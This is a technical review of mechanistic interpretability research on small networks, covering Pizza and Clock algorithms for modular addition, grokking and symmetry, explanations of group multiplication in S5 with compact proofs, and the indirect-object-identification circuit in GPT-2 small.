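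Model A's design nearly guarantees its symmetricity of 99.37%, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With constant attention, both embeddings reach the MLP block mainly as a sum, and any function of E_a + E_b has identical gradients with respect to E_a and E_b. The gradients can differ only through a direct connection that carries the second number past the attention layer. The result does rule out Clock's multiplication, but a network could in principle take the midpoint, rescale it to a standard length, double its angle and produce exactly Clock's logits. The low distance irrelevance rules out that possibility.

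The Pizza formula also implies that each circle is weak at specific differences. Model A's three main circles had k = 17, 3 and 44. The factor nearly vanishes at differences of 26 and 33 for k = 17, 10 and 49 for k = 3, and 2 and 57 for k = 44. With only one circle, Model A's accuracy did fall to zero at particular differences, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, overall accuracy rose to 91.4%, because each circle works at differences where the others are weak. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not vary with the difference, and three circles gave 100%.

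Model A had three more circles, each with twice the k of a main one. On these, the midpoint contributes −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, where w is the value for the corresponding main circle. The first factor is positive exactly where the main circle is weakest. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%.

In a simpler network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced Pizza in the weights. One circle fed 44 neurons, and their combined output for an input at angle t was close to 8 cos(2t + 2). Apart from the constant scale and phase shift, this is the angle doubling that Pizza requires.

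To see how the design affects which algorithm is learned, they trained many transformers with attention ranging from fully constant to fully learned. Pizza was more common when attention was closer to constant, and Clock when it was closer to learned. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved as networks became wider. But the attention design did not fully determine the algorithm. A very wide transformer with ordinary attention learned Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers.

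### One map or two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that constant and learned attention lead to different algorithms. They start from an earlier finding that most neurons in the first MLP layer are "simple", meaning that before the ReLU they compute

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where each neuron has its own φ and φ′. Consider all the neurons that share one value of w. If φ equals φ′ in every neuron, their activity depends only on E_a + E_b and traces out a disc, which is Pizza's disc of midpoints. Otherwise it depends on all four coordinates, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and traces out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input number. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc. Clock's point for a + b cannot appear at this stage, because it requires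 products.

Their hypothesis is that all these networks approximate the same map from the torus to the circle,

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃),

and differ only in the intermediate shapes they pass through. The map is the pair of multiplication formulas from Clock, but a network can approximate it over several layers without performing the multiplications as such.

In both the Pizza and the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons, which indicates a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the gap between the distributions of these pairs, the constant-attention and learned-attention networks differed by only about 0.03. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.20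 from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, whose first layer formed a torus.

They then recalculated the two scores on every combination of a, b and c. The results for constant and learned attention overlapped, so neither score always identifies the design. However, the gap between the two groups in gradient symmetricity was 0.78 on the same kind of measure, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference.

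The refutation of Clock for Model A still holds. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also find a disc there, and their account doesn't explain why a Clock network's correct logit would follow the Pizza factor so closely. The claim that Model B runs Clock is less secure. Model B's first layer forms a disc, and its gradient symmetricity is 33%, where an ideal Clock would have 0%. But Pizza wouldn't explain its distance irrelevance of 0.85, or why its accuracy on a single circle doesn't depend on the difference. A mixture seems more likely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with learned attention contain an additional term that depends directly on a + b, as Clock would need, and Zhong and colleagues had allowed for hybrids.

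The argument that Clock cannot occur in the first layer relies on describing its neurons as simple, which means by definition that they contain no products. The argument is only as strong as the fit of that description, and the neurons with the additional term do not fit it exactly. The idea of a common map also rules out very little, because any network that places its inputs on circles and adds correctly must map points on a torus to answers on a circle, just as any two sorting programs map the same lists to the same sorted lists. The substantive claims are about the intermediate steps, and how finely to distinguish those steps is also disputed for networks trained on other groups.

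### When networks acquire the symmetry

Networks trained on modular addition often memorize the training pairs long before they can answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, propose that what happens in between is the acquisition of the task's symmetries. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. Throughout training, they measured how far the predicted probabilities for (a, b) differed from those for (b, a), and how far the predictions for (x + y) + z differed from those for x + (y + z). They describe three stages:

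- The network memorizes the training pairs.
- Violations of the symmetries decline, and accuracy on new pairs rises to 100%.
- The embeddings settle into a few dimensions and form circles.

The same order appeared in five other modular operations and in tasks about distances in graphs and comparisons between people. Over 20 runs of each task, networks whose violation was below a characteristic level had generally reached perfect accuracy and those above it had not, although the boundary was not sharp.

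This correlation doesn't show which change drives the other. A network that confidently gives the right answer for every pair must be commutative and associative, so violations have to be low by the time accuracy is perfect. Hwang and Park therefore also trained networks with a penalty for violating the symmetries. These networks generalized sooner, up to 100 times sooner in one setting, which is better evidence that the symmetries help. But such a penalty can give the network information about the answers as well as favor symmetric solutions. If the network has learned 7 + 12 from the training data, a penalty for treating 12 + 7 differently in effect gives it the answer to 12 + 7.

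Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, show that having a symmetry in the training data is not enough to make a network generalize. They used addition modulo 97 with half of the pairs for training. In one version they always put (a, b) and its mirror image (b, a) on the same side of the split. Every training pair was therefore accompanied by its commuted version, yet the network did not generalize in any of ten runs. It did generalize with a random split of the same size. As they reduced the share of mirror pairs kept together from 100% toward 70%, generalization gradually returned.

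A likely reason is that the mirrored training set contains fewer distinct facts. A random half of the ordered pairs includes a + b or b + a for about 75% of all pairs of different numbers, whereas the mirrored half covers only 50%. Tian and colleagues likewise argue that the amount of training data matters only after discounting examples that the symmetry makes redundant.

Their split also shows that the usual test of generalization allows a shortcut. When half the pairs are chosen at random for training, about half of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that had memorized its training pairs and learned to ignore order would answer those held-out pairs correctly, and pass the swap test on them, without being able to add.

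A test's result can also change during training. In a network with learned attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern in the logits early on, which later faded. Not every change to a network changes its algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and altered how training distributes its corrections among neurons. The effective number of neurons carrying the computation in a layer of 256 rose from about 154 to 254, but the algorithm stayed the same by their checks. They found Pizza in none of the networks that generalized. One of their checks was fitting a trigonometric formula to the logits, which doesn't measure how many neurons produce them.

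### A lookup table and a shared rule

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives an extreme case of this gap between outputs and implementation. A lookup table for addition modulo p could store a separate list of p logits for each of the p² input pairs (a, b). A shared rule stores only one list, with a logit for each possible remainder of c − a − b modulo p, where c is a candidate answer, and uses it for every pair. If the table contains the values that the rule would produce, the two give identical predictions on all inputs. No symmetry test on their outputs can then tell them apart, because any transformed input is another input on which they agree.

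The two algorithms respond differently to internal changes. Altering the table's entry for (7, 7) doesn't affect the answer to 12 + 2, whereas altering the shared rule changes the predictions for both pairs, and for all the others, in the same way. Lžičař measures the difference by counting the independent small changes to the predictions that each mechanism allows. In the table, each pair contributes p − 1 rather than p, because adding the same constant to all its logits doesn't affect the probabilities. The total is p²(p − 1), or 201,898 for p = 59. For the shared rule it is p − 1, or 58.

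The count for the shared rule is a special case of a general formula:

independent changes = number of input–output orbits − number of input orbits.

Here the transformations add s to a, t to b and s + t to c. A change to the logits that respects the symmetry must be the same for every triple (a, b, c) in an orbit, so each orbit of triples contributes one free number. The transformations preserve c − a − b mod p, so the triples form p orbits, one for each remainder. Subtracting the number of input orbits removes the changes that only add a constant to all the logits for an input. The transformations can take any pair (a, b) to any other, so there is one input orbit, which leaves p − 1 free numbers.

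The formula also covers rules whose logits may depend on a − b, as Pizza's do. These rules keep the symmetry only when s = t. For p = 59, this gives 59 input orbits and 3,481 orbits of triples, which leaves 3,422 independent changes. This family of rules has far more freedom than the fully shared rule, but far less than the table.

We cannot tell from the count which mechanism a trained network has learned. Lžičař trained ordinary networks on addition modulo 5, 7 and 11 until they answered every pair correctly. Allowing all changes to their weights gave 100, 294 and 1,210 independent changes, the same as for a lookup table. Considering only the part of those changes that respects the symmetry gave 4, 6 and 10 for the same networks. For addition modulo 5 and 7, untrained networks with random weights gave the same counts. The count therefore depends on which changes the researcher considers,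 and that choice needs independent support, for example from the network's architecture or an intervention.

Lžičař tested one such intervention on transformers compiled from short programs that detect the letter a followed by b, so the true mechanism was known. At four intermediate steps, the changes that matched the compiled mechanism predicted the effect of an ablation almost perfectly. Every incorrect pair of the program's own named features had a relative error of at least 0.67, while the error of the best of 500 random alternatives ranged from 0.009 to 0.058 across the steps. But all 500 random alternatives did as well as the true mechanism at the programs' final output. Allowing a wider range of changes also removed the distinction at three of the four intermediate steps.

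## Group multiplication: three explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is the simplest case of multiplying the elements of a finite group. Order doesn't matter in addition, but it does in S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Three teams trained the same kind of small network to multiply in S5, and each proposed a different explanation of how the network works.

Multiplying two rearrangements means applying one after the other. In the product xy, y acts first and x second. If x swaps 1 with 2 and y swaps 2 with 3, then xy sends 3 to 2 and on to 1, whereas yx sends 3 only to 2. The network receives one of 14,400 ordered pairs (x, y) and scores all 120 candidate answers z. It has a single hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number L(x) that depends on the first input to a number R(y) that depends on the second, applies a ReLU, and contributes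 to each logit in proportion to a weight U(z):

logit of z = bias(z) + Σ U(z) · ReLU[L(x) + R(y)],

where the sum runs over the neurons. A full explanation has to specify L, R and U and show why the total is largest when z = xy.

### Matrices or cosets

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each group element x so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). Each rearrangement in S5 can act on lists of five numbers by moving the entries around. This never changes a list of five equal numbers. The lists that sum to zero form a four-dimensional space, which can't be split into smaller spaces that every rearrangement preserves. The matrices that act on this space therefore form an irreducible representation, called the standard representation. A simpler irreducible representation, the sign, assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps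 and −1 to the others. S5 has seven irreducible representations in all.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and computes the logit for each z as the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it is largest for the identity matrix, which is the product when z = xy. In the network they studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to ρ(xy) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. These results are strong evidence that the network's computation involves both representations, but they don't show how neurons that only add two numbers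 and apply a ReLU could multiply two matrices.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the one-dimensional sign representation. They noticed that L and R took only a few distinct values. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave 5 in place. Multiplying all its members by one fixed element gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that send 1 to 5. In nearly every neuron, L and R were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

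On their account, L(x) and R(y) cancel exactly when xy belongs to a particular coset, so each neuron carries information about whether the product sends, say, 1 to 5. Together, 25 such facts (five starting points times five destinations) identify the product. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, took this result to refute the claim that networks generally multiply group elements through representations.

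### Combining the neurons

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both descriptions of single neurons were correct, but that neither specified how the neurons work together. Their own account relies on what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irreducible representation ρ merely exchange with one another. For the standard representation, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors b₁ to b₅, and ρ(x) turns b₁ into b₂ whenever x sends 1 to 2. The circuit has a neuron for every pair (i, j), with

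L(x) = bᵢ · ρ(x)a, R(y) = −a · ρ(y)bⱼ, U(z) = −bᵢ · ρ(z)bⱼ

up to scaling. The vector a is the same in all 25 neurons.

These formulas become simpler if we write s(k) for the number a · b_k and treat it as a score for object k. Since the matrices only exchange the five vectors, the neuron's activation is

ReLU[s(x⁻¹(i)) − s(y(j))],

where y(j) is where y sends j, and x⁻¹(i) is the object that x sends to i. If these are the same object, the scores cancel, and xy sends j to i. For example, let the five scores be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with x and y the two swaps above. In the neuron for i = 1 and j = 3, both scores belong to object 2, so the activation is 0. This is as it should be, since xy sends 3 to 1. In the neuron for i = 5 and j = 3, the scores are 2 and −1, so the activation is 3. That neuron lowers the logit of every candidate that sends 3 to 5, relative to the other candidates.

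Only five of the 25 neurons count against a given candidate z, one for each j, namely those with i = z(j). Up to a constant that is the same for every input and candidate, the circuit therefore gives

logit of z = −Σⱼ ReLU[s(x⁻¹(z(j))) − s(y(j))].

Now write k for y(j). As j runs through the five objects, so does k, and the sum becomes

logit of z = −Σₖ ReLU[s(w(k)) − s(k)], where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. When z = xy, w leaves every object in place and the sum is zero. For any other z, w moves at least two objects. The differences s(w(k)) − s(k) always add up to zero, so if the scores are all different, at least one difference is positive and the logit is negative. The correct answer therefore has the highest logit, which in the example is 1 above that of the closest wrong answer.

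The sign representation needs only a couple of extra neurons and the bias, and their combined output is the sign of w. The idealized network as a whole therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If we replace x by gx and y by yh, where g and h are any two rearrangements, the correct answer changes from xy to gxyh, and the logits move in step:

logit of gzh on (gx, yh) = logit of z on (x, y).

This is equivariance in each argument. Suitable choices of g and h take any input pair to any other, so all 14,400 pairs form a single orbit. Running the idealized network once, with the rearrangement that changes nothing as both inputs, gives 120 logits. Every other pair gives the same logits in a different order, so this one run is enough to check the idealized network on every input.

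### Where the accounts differ

The representation account implies the same symmetry, because the trace also depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Testing for equivariance therefore can't distinguish it from the ρ-set account. The two accounts do predict different logits for wrong answers. The trace is the same for every w that is a single swap, but in the ρ-set circuit with the scores above, swapping 1 with 2 lowers the logit by 1, and swapping 1 with 5 lowers it by 4.

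The coset account doesn't imply the symmetry. It requires L and R to cancel on the right coset, which happens for any set of distinct scores, and it allows each neuron to have its own set. If the scores differ between neurons, replacing y(j) by k no longer removes x and y from the formula, because they still determine which scores apply to each term. Wu and colleagues list other gaps, such as that the coset account explains little about the weights U and nothing about the bias.

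The three accounts are compatible at the level of a single neuron. Wu and colleagues prove that L or R has the ρ-set form exactly when it is built from one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. The new claims are about how neurons relate to each other, above all that the neurons share the vector a and that every pair (i, j) is present.

Later theory supports part of this picture. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn group multiplication one irreducible representation at a time. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analyze networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU. They prove, for an approximation to the training process, that each neuron almost surely settles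 on one irreducible representation (with its complex conjugate, if different). They also derive a relation between L, R and U that matches the one Wu and colleagues measured. But their theorem doesn't require the vectors to form a ρ-set or the neurons to share *a*, both of which the symmetry proof needs.

The ρ-set account may also explain an earlier result. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations, but networks trained on S5 learned the standard four-dimensional representation much more often than the other four-dimensional one. A circuit for the standard representation needs 25 neurons because its smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors, while a circuit for the other needs 100 because its smallest ρ-set has 10. Wu and colleagues report that set size correctly orders all the representations by how often networks learn them. The middle of that ranking is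 weak evidence, because Chughtai and colleagues describe three of the frequencies as about equal. Set size also can't fully explain the frequencies in other network designs. In the squaring networks, higher-dimensional representations were more common, which He and colleagues attribute to their larger share of the random starting weights.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A trained network never matches an idealized one exactly, so the symmetry proof doesn't directly apply to it. To handle trained networks, Wu and colleagues use compact proofs, a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A false explanation can lower the bound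 but can never push it above the true accuracy. A good explanation should give a high bound in less time than trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

The verifier for the ρ-set account works in four steps:

1. It builds the idealized network. The explanation assigns each neuron a representation, a ρ-set and its vectors, and the verifier checks that the sets really are ρ-sets and that a is constant.
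2. It runs the idealized network once to find its margin M, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. By equivariance, M is the same for all 14,400 pairs.
3. For each pair, it computes an upper limit D on how much of that margin the real network could lose. D covers the largest difference between the two networks on any wrong answer, plus any shortfall of the real network on the correct one.
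4. It counts the pairs for which M is greater than D. On these pairs the real network must answer correctly, and their share is the accuracy bound.

Suppose M is 5 and, on some pair, the real network's wrong logits differ from the ideal ones by at most 2 and its correct logit is at most 1 too low. The correct answer then still leads by at least 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Calculating the exact differences would take as long as testing the network directly, so the verifier uses the weights to compute a looser upper bound on them, which takes less time.

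For the coset account, Wu and colleagues wrote a separate verifier that builds an idealized network by averaging the weights over each coset. Without the symmetry, this verifier can't get the margin from a single run, so it uses the weakest response consistent with the account. They tested the verifiers on networks that started from different random weights and were trained on 40% of the pairs.

| Method, S5 networks | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
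|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |
| Coset account | 0% | – |

Trying all 14,400 pairs gives a network's real accuracy in about two seconds. The bound tested whether the explanation captured enough of the network to derive that accuracy with less computation. It did for about half the networks, and for 45 of them the bound was at least 95%.

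The 91.7% deserves less weight than the 50.4%, because Wu and colleagues identified the poorly fitting networks while investigating low bounds. The timing also understates the total time, because it leaves out extracting the explanation from the weights. They ran the extraction several times for each network and kept the explanation with the best bound. This is legitimate, because every bound is valid, but it adds to the time left out. The same approach gave no useful bound on the networks' loss.

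### The networks that did not fit

The two averages imply that the other 45 networks contributed essentially nothing to the overall average, because 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%. Wu and colleagues examined the weights and found two kinds of departure from the account.

In some networks the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, so the neurons used different scores and the change of variables failed for the reason given above. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Even so, their vectors all lay in a two-dimensional plane.

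In other networks, some of the pairs (i, j) had no neuron. The symmetry proof needs a neuron for every pair, because it relies on changes to x and y only rearranging the terms of the sum. If the neuron for (1, 3) is missing, the comparison of scores left out of the sum varies with the inputs, so the remaining sum still depends on x and y separately. Wu and colleagues suspect that such networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, as some modular-addition networks seem to do.

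Less demanding tests would have missed both problems. The networks answered almost every input pair correctly, so their answers obeyed the symmetry. Their neurons were also built from single representations and constant on cosets, as the two earlier accounts require. The problems were detectable because the proof needed a shared *a* and a complete set of pairs, and these networks didn't have them. Such a failure removes the only reason the explanation gave for expecting a network's logits to keep the symmetry, though the logits may still keep it.

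Misfits were about as common in S4, the group of rearrangements of four objects, at 48% of the networks. In A5, the 60 rearrangements in S5 with sign +1, they made up 78%. In both groups, missing pairs were more often the cause than in S5. The ρ-set account is therefore well supported for many S5 networks, but it isn't a general account of how networks perform group multiplication.

### A control for the coset interventions

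Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by altering their S5 networks in several ways, and accuracy rose or fell as they expected from the account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just 0, so these networks can't be using cosets in the sense the account requires. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

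| Intervention | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with average +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with average −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but every intervention had the same kind of effect in both groups.

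The results have simpler explanations. Exchanging the embeddings is harmful even when a + b equals b + a, because each embedding then meets weights that training had fitted to the other. The absolute value had seemed the most telling case, since it lowered the loss of the S5 networks and Stander and colleagues argued that the representation account didn't predict this. A ReLU can be written as

ReLU(u) = ½u + ½|u|.

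In the ρ-set circuit, the ½u parts cancel when added over all the neurons, because the differences between scores sum to zero, so only the ½|u| parts affect the answer. Replacing the ReLU with |u| doubles the useful part of the logits, which makes a correct network more confident and lowers its loss. Reversing both signs has no effect because it leaves |u| unchanged. Any network in which the ½u parts cancel will behave this way, whether or not it uses cosets.

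These interventions could still have counted against the coset account, for example if reversing both signs had ruined the S5 networks' performance. But passing such a test is weak support for a mechanism when a network that can't use that mechanism also passes.

The control modulo 53 does not rule out every coset-like explanation, because the networks could be using what McCracken and colleagues call "approximate cosets". An approximate coset is a run of neighboring numbers when the numbers are arranged around a circle with a suitable step between them. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons with wave-shaped inputs are active only on these sets, which also exist for prime moduli. But as they acknowledge, their result holds for all wave-shaped functions, so finding approximate cosets in a modular-addition network adds little to the earlier finding that its neurons follow waves.

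### Whether the coset account is refuted

Wu and colleagues warn that a vacuous bound, such as 0%, is not strong evidence against an explanation. The bound has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, and the verifier adds up the worst possible effects of small deviations across many neurons. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the accumulation of such errors as a main obstacle to the method. Translating an informal explanation into a verifier also involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions for the coset account may have been harsher than necessary. Because that account ignores the bias, which was large in practice, they also trained networks without one, but the bounds were still 0%.

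The coset account is based on the observation that L and R are nearly constant on cosets, which held in every network they examined. The ρ-set account implies this observation, because s(x⁻¹(i)) is the same for all 24 rearrangements x that send a given object to i. The coset account is therefore correct as a description of single neurons but incomplete as an algorithm. Wu and colleagues prove that a coset network would be perfectly accurate if its weights met certain further conditions, but the trained networks don't closely meet them. This is evidence against the account with those conditions added, which is more specific than anything Stander and colleagues proposed.

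Similarly, where the ρ-set account's own bound was 0%, the bound alone would not have shown that the account was wrong about those networks. The evidence against it came from their weights, where *a* varied or pairs were missing.

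## Indirect object identification: swapping names and repeating them

Researchers trained the small arithmetic networks for a single task, but GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned from ordinary text and can do many things. For example, it can continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed the behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads and proposed an algorithm that these heads carry out. The task has since become a standard test case, and Seth and colleagues call it the most replicated one in research on finding circuits.

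### The circuit and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt introduces two people and then repeats one of them, the subject, as the giver. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

That score compares only the two names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small produced the right name as its next word on 92% of the prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own prompts.

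The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

An attention head "attends" to a position when it draws information from there. Three classes of heads correspond to the three steps:

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repetition.
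- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the second "John" and write a signal that steers later heads away from him.
- Name mover heads also work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Induction heads and previous token heads together detect the repetition in another way. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers matter mostly when an experimenter ablates the regular name movers.

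To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, replacing each activation with its average over prompts that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The circuit alone retained 87% of the model's logit difference. This strongly supported the choice of heads, but other tests showed gaps. Ablating all the regular name movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups took over. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the model must contain relevant components that the circuit lacks.

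*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies this kind of compensation with pairs of prompts that are identical except that the two names are swapped. The experimenter moves the outputs of two name movers a fraction k of the way toward their values on the partner prompt. This multiplies the part of the output that distinguishes the names by 1 − 2k. That part vanishes at k = ½ and reverses at k = 1. The name symmetry therefore lets the experimenter adjust a head's contribution gradually, whereas an ordinary ablation only removes it.

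### What each change to the names predicts

Mueller and colleagues pair each prompt in their benchmark with eight altered versions. Their example describes Nick and John at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", so the next word should be "John". The table lists five of the alterations and what should happen to three possible internal signals under each. The other three combine renaming with the swaps.

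| Change | Names in order | Correct answer | Subject's name | Subject's place in the first clause | Is a name repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nick, John, Nick | John | Nick | first | yes |
| Exchange the names in the first clause | John, Nick, Nick | John | Nick | second | yes |
| Change who acts | Nick, John, John | Nick | John | second | yes |
| Do both | John, Nick, John | Nick | John | first | yes |
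| Rename both people | Max, Fred, Max | Fred | Max | first | yes |
| Let a third person act | Nick, John, Bob | none | – | – | no |

Name movers should follow the column of correct answers. A head that only signals repetition should respond only to the last change. Exchanging the names in the first clause changes the subject's position but keeps his name, so it separates heads that carry the position from heads that carry the name. Doing both swaps also separates them, since the name changes and the position stays the same.

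The proposed algorithm removes a name, so it would be natural to expect the S-inhibition heads to transmit that name. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from altered prompts into runs on the original. If the heads transmitted only the subject's name, patching from a prompt with the first clause exchanged would do nothing, since the subject is still Nick. In fact it reversed the model's preference, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. The full results were:

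| Name in the patched signal | Original position | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated person | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the results with the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the main message to the name movers is not to attend to the first name, or not to attend to the second, depending on where the subject is. Exchanging the first two names changes this signal but not the model's answer, because the right name changes position too and the name movers can still find it.

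The formula fits well, with an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference. However, all six measured values exceed the formula's by 0.14 to 0.45. This suggests that the model has a small preference for the indirect object that does not depend on the S-inhibition heads.

Further patching traced the position signal to the duplicate token heads and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts with the position changed reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. As expected of heads that carry position, their contribution changes when the names are exchanged but hardly changes when they are replaced. The S-inhibition heads separate position and name less cleanly. When Mueller and colleagues assigned each signal to whole heads,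 the best match put position in three heads and the name in the fourth, but selecting directions within the heads worked better.

"Position" could still mean several things, and exchanging the first two names changes all of them at once. Wang and colleagues lengthened the opening of the sentence, which moved every name by the same amount, and the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after). That ruled out absolute position, and they expected the signal to be the distance between the two mentions of the subject. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke the heads' outputs into features and concluded instead that the signal is whether the repeated name comes after the "and" in "John and Mary".

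The model may also reach the same answer by different routes for the two name orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. The important signals identify the second item of a pair when the indirect object comes second, but are more general cues, such as a word's role in a parallel structure, when it comes first.

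A circuit found with one name order may therefore describe the other poorly. In one comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on prompts with the indirect object first scored 0.87 on that order and 0.54 on the reverse. A circuit found on the reverse order scored 0.94 on that order and 0.93 on prompts with the indirect object first. The gap was much smaller in other comparisons in the paper, so its size depends on the model and the method.

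### Swap graphs

The tests so far started with a guess about what a head carries. With a swap graph, the experimenter instead looks for changes to a prompt that make little difference to what a head does. The experimenter takes a set of prompts and, for every pair, runs the model on one prompt while giving the chosen head the input it would have had on the other. If the model's output barely changes, the two prompts get a strong link. Strongly linked prompts form groups, and the experimenter looks for a property that is the same within each group and differs between groups. With 100 prompts this takes 10,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model.

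For head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name movers, the groups follow the indirect object. Prompts with the same indirect object are interchangeable as inputs to this head, as the circuit explanation implies. A few outliers in the middle of the graph had different indirect objects but strong links to one another, and all of them were about giving someone a "bone". Not every prompt with a bone was an outlier, so the bone alone doesn't explain the outliers. The model may rely on something other than the two names on some prompts with a bone.

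Other heads also fit the earlier results. Exchanging only the part of head 9.9's input that determines where it attends splits the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. S-inhibition head 8.6 gives the same two groups, with partial subgroups for the subject's name. That matches the formula, in which position has the larger coefficient.

The groups for head 9.7, a weak backup name mover, correspond to the gender of the subject. The algorithm does not use gender, and a researcher who tested only the swaps in the table would probably have missed this pattern.

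Reading each group as one value of a stored variable can be a mistake. If a component stores a single variable, two inputs that give that variable the same value will always be interchangeable. The converse can fail, as simple programs show:

- A program returns a × b, and the component stores b. When a is 0, b can take any value without changing the output. When a is not 0, b does matter, so an exchange may be harmless in one direction and not in the other.
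- A program returns the remainder when a is divided by b, and the component stores a. The numbers 22 and 46 are interchangeable when b is 2, but not when b is 10.
- A program reports whether a + b is odd, and the component stores the sum. Sums of 7 and 11 are interchangeable, so the groups show only odd and even.

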